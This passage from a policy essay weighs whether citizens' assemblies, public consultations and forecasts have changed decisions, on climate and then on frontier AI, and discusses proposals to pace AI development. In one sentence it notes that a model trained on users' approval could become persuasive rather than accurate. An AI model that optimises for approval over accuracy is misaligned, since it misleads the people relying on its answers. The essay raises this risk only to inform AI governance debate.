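In total, 51 recommendations, or about 10%, changed a decision. All but three of these were from France. Outside France, the rate was three in roughly 340, or less than 1%. The coders were too uncertain to judge another 62 recommendations. Even if all of those had changed a decision, the overall rate would be 23%.

The assemblies didn't fail because they were timid. Pfeffer's team compared each recommendation with government policy at the time the assembly began and rated 328 as more ambitious, 132 as about the same and only one as less ambitious. The exception came from Germany, where members rejected capturing and storing carbon in favor of peatlands and trees. The team couldn't rate 29 others. (These figures add up to 490 rather than 488, a small discrepancy in the dissertation.)

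The "more ambitious" category is broad, including both a ban on domestic flights and a campaign about the benefits of living locally. The study didn't estimate how much each proposal would reduce emissions or what it would cost, so a more ambitious proposal isn't necessarily better. The assignment probably explains part of the result. People whom a government asks for solutions to the climate crisis are unlikely to suggest doing less, and they can leave out measures they dislike, as the French members did with a carbon tax. Finland asked its assembly to assess the government's proposals instead of writing new ones, and the results were reportedly less ambitious.

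Recommendations that failed mostly did so in one of two ways. The coders found 284 cases in which the government ignored or rejected what members proposed, and 211 in which the proposal added nothing to existing or planned policy. Some recommendations with several parts counted in both groups. The second kind of failure seems easier to prevent, because officials could tell members early what the government is already doing.

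The successful recommendations usually advanced work that was already under way. Twenty-nine added something substantial to an existing plan, and 29 encouraged policymakers or sped up their work. Eight introduced an idea that policymakers hadn't seriously considered, and seven broke a deadlock. Here too, a recommendation could count more than once. The team found no case of an assembly stopping a planned policy or reversing a government's position.

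That last result matters for anyone who hopes an assembly could restrain a government or company determined to go ahead with something. But it comes from assemblies that governments asked to propose new climate measures, so they had few occasions to try to stop anything.

Another limit is that the study followed each assembly for only one to three years, and a government that rejects an idea in 2021 may reconsider it in 2030. The study also counts decisions rather than what happened as a result. Both limits could change the totals, but they wouldn't easily explain why France did so much better than the rest.

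### What reviews of the research add

Reviews of the wider literature are more positive. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* summarizes 66 studies from 24 countries in 19 findings. It reports that assemblies reliably increase members' knowledge and political skills, and that people who only hear about an assembly may come to trust government more. On policy, it says assemblies can broaden legislators' perspectives, get around deadlocks and give governments a mandate for long-term action.

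The word "can" matters in these findings because each is supported by at least three studies, which is enough to establish that something happens but not how often. The French convention alone would justify saying that assemblies can break deadlocks. People Powered promotes public participation and wrote the summary partly to help people argue for more assemblies.

Many of the underlying studies have a similar problem. In *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, Pope describes a July 2026 People Powered webinar where one speaker warned that organizers often report on their own assemblies and rarely look at long-term results. An organizer who wants to run another assembly has little reason to ask whether the last one was necessary. Pope, who is enthusiastic about assemblies, reports that the speakers agreed quick policy change happens but is rare.

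Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reviewed 121 articles about assemblies and similar bodies on climate and energy. They found gaps in the research on several kinds of impact, including whether these bodies make policy fairer or governments more accountable. They also studied cases in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, and concluded that assemblies need strong political commitment and a clear purpose.

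Nobody can calculate a general success rate from this literature, partly because the total number of assemblies is unknown. The OECD had counted 716 when it stopped in 2023. The webinar's organizers guessed a thousand, which Pope thinks is far too low, since Germany alone held 58 in 2025. Researchers have studied only a fraction of all assemblies, and probably not a representative one.

### When assemblies influence decisions

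Pfeffer concludes that assemblies change decisions mainly when political leaders give them real authority and actively support them. In France, the president promised to act on the proposals and then ordered ministries to draft a law from them. In the other five cases, nobody with enough power had made such a commitment:

- The German assembly was a private initiative that hoped to influence the next coalition's program.
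- The UK assembly belonged to parliamentary committees, and the government took little interest.
- The Scottish assembly was parliament's idea, and the government that commissioned it gave it too little support.
- In Austria, the conservative half of the coalition came to see the assembly as a project of the Greens and criticized it openly.
- In Berlin, a Green minister used the assembly to put pressure on her coalition partners.

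The pattern is convincing, but it rests on one success. France also had the largest budget, the most legal help, heavy press coverage and a recent wave of violent protests that its president badly needed to answer. From this one case, a researcher can't tell which of these mattered most, or whether Macron's promise would have achieved as much in a calmer year. Ireland adds some support for the pattern, since its parliament set up the assembly, sent its report to a committee and then called a referendum.

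A commitment also works partly by making refusal embarrassing. Once Macron had promised to pass the proposals on unfiltered, journalists and opposition parties attacked every change the government made. Pfeffer thinks this pressure increased the convention's influence, but it also convinced the public that the convention had failed. Other leaders may conclude that promising less is safer. Survey research that Pfeffer cites suggests that trust in the political system rises when governments honor an assembly's recommendations and falls when they don't.

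The choice of subject probably matters as well. The webinar's speakers recommended issues that are already on the agenda and that politicians would act on if they had some protection, but where deep divisions in the community have left them stuck. Irish abortion law fits almost perfectly. A small current example is the pay of council members in Lexington, Kentucky, since voters tend to resent politicians who raise their own salaries. An assembly there recommended paying council members the average full-time wage, and by August 2026 the proposal had passed the first steps toward the autumn ballot.

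An assembly's influence is hard to prove because assemblies do best where leaders are already inclined to act, and those leaders might have acted without one. An assembly can still make them a little bolder or quicker, which is useful if delay is harmful.

Powerful opponents can undo much of this. One French insider said a proposal's fate depended solely on how violent and strong the opposition was. Others mentioned conflicts with the constitution or EU law, vague wording, and trade-offs that members hadn't considered. Some complained that members had heard too little from business, which gave opponents an argument against the results. Better evidence sessions and legal advice can help with those problems, but the Scottish case suggests that good design isn't enough unless the government wants the members' advice.

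Pfeffer and colleagues tested whether an assembly could bypass reluctant politicians by persuading the public. In survey experiments in the US and Germany, people read an endorsement of a carbon tax from an assembly, a government, environmental groups or scientists. When the tax would cost a household about $50 a month, the assembly's endorsement raised support, but no more than the government's did. Scientists were the most persuasive. Telling people more about how the assembly worked helped only slightly. A real assembly might do better if it dominated the news for months, though most national climate assemblies have attracted little public attention.

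Pfeffer suggests making assemblies less dependent on politicians' goodwill, for example by giving them a permanent right to put subjects on the agenda, or to delay or veto some decisions. No government in the study had granted such powers. Surveys suggest that most people don't want assemblies to have exclusive power over decisions, though they might accept a shared role. Politicians would also have to give up some of their own power, and they can now ignore an assembly without consequences.

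## Cases in which these tools were applied to decisions about AI

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have asked several thousand people how AI should behave or how society should handle it, and forecasters have tried to tell officials what to expect. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of this changed a decision about whether to train or release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). A few of the consultations changed companies' rules for their models, and one may have influenced a law on online advertising.

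| Deliberation | Participants | Subject | Clearest known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | One principle in the rules for a released model |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Ways to decide how AI should behave | A team at OpenAI that works on public input |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should treat their users | Advice to Meta |
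| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 people | Honest information online | Possibly parts of an anti-fraud law |
| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | AI in the European Union | Advice, after the EU had agreed its AI law |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 people | AI in society | 20 proposals |
| Irish assembly | Nobody yet | AI, digitalization and technology | Still only a proposal in November 2026 |

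### The rules that companies give their models

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers decide what values an AI model learns. Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on a "constitution", written principles that an AI system uses to judge and revise the model's answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write a constitution.

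Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a process in which about 1,000 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, could use Polis to vote on existing rules for an AI model or add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on fewer than 40 statements. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded the popular ones as instructions for a model. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own.

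Like other Polis conversations, the Collective Constitutional AI experiment was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* nonetheless presents it as a kind of "Alignment Assembly".

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and religion, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is unusually clean evidence of influence because researchers could train a second model without the public's rules, whereas no one can observe what Ireland would have done without its citizens' assembly on abortion.

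The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one new principle, on respect for disability rights, from the experiment. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by its own staff. That May, Weinberg (2026) called the company's experiments "promising but still nascent" in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*.

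In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to run experiments. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the aim as finding new democratic processes to govern how AI behaves. The company said in advance that the results would not bind it. The recipients included the researchers behind *Generative Social Choice* and a team from vTaiwan.

Another winning team, led by Andrew Konya, had members of the US public write guidelines for what AI assistants should say about medical problems, vaccines and wars. Each round involved more than 1,500 people, took two weeks and cost around $10,000. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the finished guidelines, including at least 70% of every demographic group the team measured. National citizens' assemblies usually take months, but this process is fast enough to fit inside a delay like Anthropic's. However,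 people can say what they want from a chatbot's medical advice without much preparation. They would need far more evidence to judge whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, and the company might not want to share that evidence.

In early 2024, OpenAI set up a team to work on public input. In August 2025, it reported on a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world judged possible answers from its models. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they didn't. Public input therefore changed rules that were in use, though OpenAI chose the questions and decided which responses to act on.

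In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants were broadly willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations and behave in a humanlike way, provided users know about it. A company that sells chatbots would probably want to offer both features anyway. If Meta does so, its decision will match the participants' advice but not result from it, as with most of the recommendations that Berlin said it had adopted. The poll would have been a better test of whether public advice changes Meta's decisions if participants had rejected something the company wanted.

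### Assemblies in Taiwan and Belgium

Taiwan has the best claim to have turned a deliberation about AI into law. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people for an online discussion of how to keep information trustworthy. Fake advertisements, some using AI-generated celebrities, were a major concern. Participants supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that required this.

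Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has credited the assembly with helping to produce the law. It may well have helped, since a few months is quick for legislation that large platforms dislike. But Taiwan had already tightened its rules on investment advertisements in 2023, and fraud was a pressing political issue, so the government might have acted anyway, as with Uber. The law deals with one misuse of AI, and it regulates advertising platforms rather than the development of stronger models.

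Belgium's panel on AI met too late to influence the largest decision on its subject. Negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The government convened the panel's 60 randomly chosen members for three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium was chairing meetings of EU ministers. The panel could still influence how the EU applied the act or what it did next.

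### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI. The University of Geneva and the AI Center at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organized this citizens' assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked members to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and political views.

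The lottery corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. University graduates were 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The lottery couldn't correct for whatever made 9 out of 10 people ignore the letter. The organizers suspect that the technical subject discouraged some of them.

Members wrote 20 proposals, half addressed to society and half to policymakers. They asked for a federal AI office, a task force on cybercrime, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit how organizations use AI.

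None of the proposals would limit the development of more powerful models. This is a little surprising because 63% of questionnaire respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about job losses. The members' preamble does call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. But the members had four days to cover all of AI, and nobody asked them to advise on a particular decision. A group in that position will tend to list sensible things governments could do, whether or not any government is about to choose among them.

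The organizers supplied much of the expertise. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture and spoke again on the second day. One proposal asks for lasting research funding for universities, with EPFL among the examples. This doesn't mean anyone steered the members. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and Swiss respondents already trusted universities more than any other institution on AI. Still, an assembly that might recommend restricting AI research should probably have a different host.

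On average, members viewed AI more favorably at the end than at the start. The published summary doesn't compare them with people who didn't take part, so the change could have come from the lectures, the discussions or something in the news.

Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but EPFL does not report that any authority promised to respond to the proposals. The organizers plan to publicize the proposals and explore how future debates could use them. In this respect the assembly resembles Germany's privately organized climate assembly of 2021. Pfeffer's team found no decisions that the German assembly had changed.

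### Ireland's unanswered request

Ireland has used citizens' assemblies more successfully than almost any other country, so it would be a natural place to hold one on AI. A parliamentary committee on AI recommended this in December 2025 (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*), as one of 85 recommendations. The assembly's purpose would be to give the public a say on AI policy and ethics (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*).

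The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, debated the committee's report in February 2026. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, called a civic discussion "a really good idea" but didn't commit to an assembly (Oireachtas, 2026). She was much more specific about other recommendations, such as an AI office, which already had a start-up budget of €1.5 million and an opening date.

The committee asked again in June. James Geoghegan, its vice chair, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action". Fine Gael is one of the parties in government, so the request did not come only from the opposition. A week later, the prime minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament that he had proposed a forum where the government, unions and employers would examine AI's effects on work,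 according to the Oireachtas (2026) record for 16 June.

Martin went ahead with that forum in October (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). In the same week, he presented his ministers with plans for a cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee*, 2026). Both bodies consist of politicians and organized interests, with no members chosen by lottery. In November, Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time on the technology's trade-offs (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026).

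Both houses of parliament must pass a resolution to create an assembly, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). If they did so in December 2026 and the process took as long as the one on abortion, a decision would come in October 2028. That could still be useful for education or employment policy, but it would be far too late for any model a company is planning now. Ireland also has little power over whether an American company trains one.

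### AI 2027 as advice to officials

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, seems to have had a more prominent reader than any other deliberation about AI. The nonprofit's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewed the Good Judgment Project's methods before he worked at OpenAI. The scenario describes how AI could overtake human abilities within a few years, with one ending in which the AI race continues and another in which it slows down.

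AI 2027 is a collective forecast only in a loose sense, because a handful of people wrote it, using trend data, conversations with experts and tabletop exercises. In these exercises, 8 to 14 people spend about four hours playing roles such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company. Players can learn how their choices might interact, but the exercise's accuracy can't be measured with a Brier score.

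In an appeal for funding, the AI Futures Project (2025) counted about a million visitors to the scenario's website and about 35 tabletop exercises, and said it planned to run several for senior officials in Washington. The most concrete effect it reported was that two people said an exercise had caused them to shift their career path. It mentioned no change in government policy, which a group asking for money would normally do if it knew of one.

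Vice President JD Vance read the *AI 2027* scenario, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a blog post, quotes him telling the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the danger became serious. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. The blog post argues that most readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe development. If so, the scenario could have made some officials keener to race, the opposite of what its authors wanted.

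The strongest claims about AI 2027's influence come from a critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he writes that many of the scenario's talking points caught on in Washington. He also says that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when one of its authors moved the expected dates back. Marcus had attacked the scenario from the start, and his criticism matters more if the government relied on the scenario. He doesn't name any decision that it changed.

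Krishnan's reaction does point to a weakness of scenarios as advice. Readers can easily take a single story with a year in its title as a firm prediction. The authors weren't confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2027 or soon after, and in their funding appeal they considered adding an ending with longer timelines to make that clear. A table of probabilities by year would have conveyed their doubts better, but it probably wouldn't have drawn a million people to a website.

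In July 2026, the group published a new essay calling for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### Forecasts in the form of policy advice

In 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tried to make forecasts easier for officials to use by running a competition in which entrants had to work out what forecasts meant for policy. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and two days to make a recommendation, which leaves little time to decide how a 30% chance of something should affect that recommendation.

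The Centre supplied forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects such as AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants used them to write a policy paper for a particular political leader. They had to set out the options and recommend one, using a four-page template similar to what ministers receive from their staff. People with experience in national security, energy, the military and AI policy in Britain and the US judged the 29 submissions. The organizers highlighted papers on a possible crash in the market for AI chips, British rules for autonomous weapons, AI-enabled hacking, and deaths from disease outbreaks linked to language models.

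This format adds the recommendation that forecasting platforms leave out, but it also adds a new source of error, because a good forecast can support a bad recommendation. The judges could assess how sensible and readable the advice was, but not whether the forecasts would prove accurate or whether a minister would have followed the advice. The organizers intended to pass the best papers on to decision-makers, who hadn't asked the questions the papers addressed.

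### What Anthropic's delay would achieve

The forecast that came closest to a decision about a frontier model concerned Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks, which the company announced on 30 November 2026. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the next day, Lifland (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's estimate, based on its model of AI progress, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

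Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate about 95% of the delay disappears. This is mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep researching better methods with the models they already have, and the next model will benefit from that work when training starts.

Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to the AI Futures Project's model, doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay AI's ability to fully automate that research by a median of about two weeks, and its ability to automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The paper uses the same model, so its result doesn't independently confirm the other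 estimates.

After seeing estimates like these, a company that wanted to slow dangerous capabilities, and had assumed that a six-week delay would set them back six weeks, might choose the repeated wait instead. But nobody will ever be able to score the estimates for accuracy. The AI Futures Project also wants AI companies to pause their research, so it has a reason to find a smaller measure inadequate, though it did describe the 14-day wait as worthwhile.

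Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, so the decision could be useful even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. For example, its engineers might use the six weeks to fix a flaw that would have let someone steal the new model, which would be a real benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. To judge the decision as a whole, someone would have to estimate how much safer the six weeks will make the model, which the AI Futures Project's figure doesn't cover.

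The estimate came too late to affect the original decision, even though the group had been working on such questions for months and published within a day of the announcement. Anthropic could have had the figure before it decided if it had been willing to tell outsiders what it was considering.

### Why the decision to train or release stayed with the companies

The companies that consulted the public asked how a model should behave and assumed that the model would exist. A new principle about disability rights costs Anthropic very little, while a public vote against releasing a model could cost it billions of dollars and help its rivals. The Swiss and Irish governments had less to lose by asking a harder question, but neither country controls a frontier laboratory.

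Konya's team showed that a large group can agree on guidelines in two weeks, and the AI Futures Project produced an estimate in a day. A company could in principle combine the two, by asking forecasters how much risk a release would add and a panel of citizens how much risk they would accept. In the cases here, the forecasters and the public worked on separate projects, and the people deciding whether to train or release a model hadn't asked either group for an answer.

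## Arguments about whether more time would help

Another year of work on forecasting and deliberation won't change what a laboratory does if it never consults forecasters or citizens before it trains or releases a model. Yet people who want to slow AI down and people who want to build decision tools faster both tend to treat time as the main shortage, which is probably true for some tools but not for others.

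### A tool's value as a product

A tool has to be ready before the decision, the decision-maker has to use it, and its use has to change the decision. The expected benefit is therefore

P(ready in time) × P(used, if ready) × P(changes the decision, if used) × gain from the better decision

The table multiplies the three probabilities for an imaginary tool. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ready in time | Used if ready | Changes the decision if used | All three |
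|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1.0% |
| A delay to finish the tool | 90% | 10% | 20% | 1.8% |
| A binding promise to consult the tool | 50% | 60% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 20% | 10.8% |

The delay makes the tool very likely to be ready but adds only 0.8 percentage points to the total, because the laboratory will probably ignore the tool. A promise by the laboratory to consult the tool adds 5 points without any delay. The same delay then adds another 4.8 points, six times as much as it adds without the promise.

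Suppose the better decision would be worth $10 billion and the delay would cost $200 million. The delay's effect through this tool would be worth $80 million without the promise, which is less than the delay would cost, and $480 million with it. Anyone who wants a delay so that such tools can mature should therefore try to get the promise first.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for a decision about frontier AI. It is reasonable to assume low use, though, because forecasts from government platforms have rarely reached decision-makers.

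The formula is a simplification. Officials are more likely to use a tool that works well, and a company in a hurry is less likely to consult anyone, so a delay could raise use as well as readiness. The gain can also be negative if people trust a tool that misleads them. A delay may also be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to these tools.

### How far AI moves while people prepare

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which is a little over threefold growth a year.

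The table shows how much horizons would grow during various delays and procedures if the current rate continued.

| What takes the time | Duration | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| One round of public guideline-writing by Konya's team | 2 weeks | 1.1-fold |
| Anthropic's minimum pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.3-fold |
| The waiting period that Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
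| An average citizens' assembly, from first meeting to last | 17 weeks | 2.1-fold |
| A forecasting question about the year ahead | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Ireland's abortion assembly, from mandate to referendum | 22 months | about 70-fold |

For a five-year forecasting question, the formula gives growth of about 100,000-fold, which mainly shows that nobody should extend the trend that far.

These figures describe how far AI would advance during an ordinary period of each length. They don't show how much progress a delay would prevent, because a company that postpones one training run can continue its other research.

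A horizon ten times as long also doesn't mean that a model is ten times as capable or dangerous. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, while a decision about release may depend on a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and many have answers that a computer can check.

The same models do worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. It should therefore be easier to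 train models to forecast next month's inflation, because the answer soon arrives, than to decide which questions a minister should ask.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. When METR revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, a shift that large equals about four months of progress, which is longer than Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting period.

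The growth rate may also rise. An earlier METR study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. An institution that plans around a doubling every 3.6 months may therefore have less time than it expects.

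### What can be hurried and what can't

AI itself can speed up the development of the software. AI forecasters nearly caught up with a team of professionals within a year, and programmers who use AI can build a new consultation website quickly.

A government could also prepare an assembly in advance. In the Irish, French and Scottish cases, organizers, officials and politicians took up more of the time than the members did. A standing assembly would already have its members, who could learn the basics of AI before any decision came up. The government could promise to respond to their advice within two weeks. Members might then be able to advise on a new model within a 60-day wait. But a standing group is an easier target for lobbyists than one that meets for a few weekends and disbands, and members who study AI for a year become less like the public they represent. Replacing some of them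 every few months would help with both problems.

A five-year forecast takes five years to check. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* proposes a partial way around this delay, which is to train language models only on text from before a certain date and test them on later events. A model trained on text up to the end of 2020 could make forecasts about 2025, and researchers could score them the same day. This would show whether a method can forecast five years ahead in principle, but not whether it works when AI is changing the world faster. The researchers would also be choosing their questions already knowing which events turned out to matter.

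Trust is also slow to build. Officials come to rely on an adviser partly by seeing what happens when the advice is unwelcome, and software can't make those occasions come sooner. The public needs to see whether a government keeps its promises to a citizens' assembly, and finding that out took more than two years in France.

### The case for building the tools now

Forethought thinks AI will soon make decision tools much easier to build. It argues that the main obstacle two years ago was the quality of the models, but that current models could support many useful tools that nobody has put enough work into building. It expects that as AI takes over research and programming, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. The hard part will then be persuading people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools are accurate on questions where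 errors are hard to detect.

Whether these tools arrive before dangerous AI systems may matter. Good verification software that appears a few months before such a system could help rivals agree on safety commitments, while the same software a few months later might be useless. 80,000 Hours warns that if people wait for the market to supply such tools, they may not get them until after human-level AI arrives. The market may also favor the wrong tools, since traders will pay for financial forecasts but few customers will pay for help with ethical reasoning.

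80,000 Hours adds that building these tools has a practical advantage over slowing AI. Slowing AI requires officials or companies to agree, while anyone can start building a tool without threatening a powerful company's profits.

An obvious objection to starting now is that if AI will soon make software cheap, writing it by hand today gains only a short head start. Forethought partly accepts this in its recommendations. It suggests starting with work that will still move at human speed, such as collecting many people's judgments about what wise decisions look like, recording how researchers reason together, and getting early versions of tools into use. It also wants to interest governments, philanthropists and AI companies in paying for computing power later. This is a good argument for funding data collection and early use now, but a weaker one for funding code.

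METR's results on judgment pose a more serious problem. Forethought expects automated research to improve forecasting tools without much trouble, because a forecaster's record is easy to check. But it admits that people can't easily tell whether an answer to a conceptual question is clarifying or merely satisfying, so a developer who trains a model on users' approval could end up with a persuasive tool instead of an accurate one. Decisions about advanced AI involve both forecasting and conceptual questions, and tools for the conceptual ones may lag well behind.

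A tool could be ready and popular but still leave decisions no better. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes a future in which officials look up a superforecaster-level probability as easily as they search the web, or call up scenarios on demand. A reader with experience in scenario planning objected that officials often gain most from sitting in a room and thinking about the future together. If software does this for them, they may lose practice and consider only the options it lists.

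Some people also worry that work on these tools would speed up dangerous AI, since a system that forecasts well may also plan well. 80,000 Hours takes this concern seriously but thinks the effect is small compared with that of the billions of dollars already going into AI. It suggests favoring lower-risk tools such as fact checkers.

### The case that institutions are the bottleneck

Weinberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues instead that the software for large, well-informed public deliberation already exists and that the obstacles are "political and bureaucratic". For example, the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed piece of land, which its staff could hardly have done by hand.

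Most public bodies don't have people who can evaluate these tools. Weinberg describes a familiar pattern in which an agency writes a loose specification, a supplier interprets it generously, and nobody uses the agency's right to inspect the algorithm. Software for public deliberation has no international monitoring standards like those for election technology. Weinberg would therefore put new funding into technical staff, certification and publicly owned platforms rather than more capable AI. The Swift Centre's policy-writing competition was based on a related view, that officials have forecasts but little time to work out how to act on them.

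Past failures support this view. More time would have done little to help the American prediction market, which lacked a permanent owner, or Scotland's climate assembly, which lacked a government that wanted its advice.

But the tools also need work. AI summaries still tend to underrepresent minority views, and when researchers last tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, the kind an official weighing a delay would ask, they did poorly. Weinberg agrees that summaries have this flaw, and would bar any tool that protects dissenting views less well than human summarizers do. Some current tools might fail that test, in which case institutions are waiting partly for better software.

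Institutions may also be less of an obstacle when officials can use cheap tools privately, such as AI forecasters. Private use would probably spread faster than anything Weinberg proposes, but it would be harder to audit. It also can't replace deliberation, which has to be public to give a decision any legitimacy.

Weinberg's remedies also take time. If an agency needs two years to hire and train a technical team, models' time horizons would, at METR's current rate, be a hundred times as long by the time the team is ready. This is a reason to slow AI development, but only if the agency starts hiring. If agencies changed nothing during a pause, the tools would improve but would be no more likely to be used.

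### The case for slowing AI down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers.

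The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but they want the world to be able to slow AI if necessary, which requires ways to check what companies and countries are doing.

They appealed to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but it would lose ground by slowing down alone and gain ground by carrying on while its rivals slowed.

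*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

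Amodei hoped in September that pacing might gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. According to Gould and Bostock, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about 126 days, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is slightly less capable. Those 18 weeks are just enough for an average assembly to hold its meetings if someone had already recruited the members. If longer waits also gained about two days for each day of waiting, gaining a year would require waiting nearly six months after every new model.

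Others want far more time. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop but is offering to slow down slightly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Amodei's whole strategy depends on the belief that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough.

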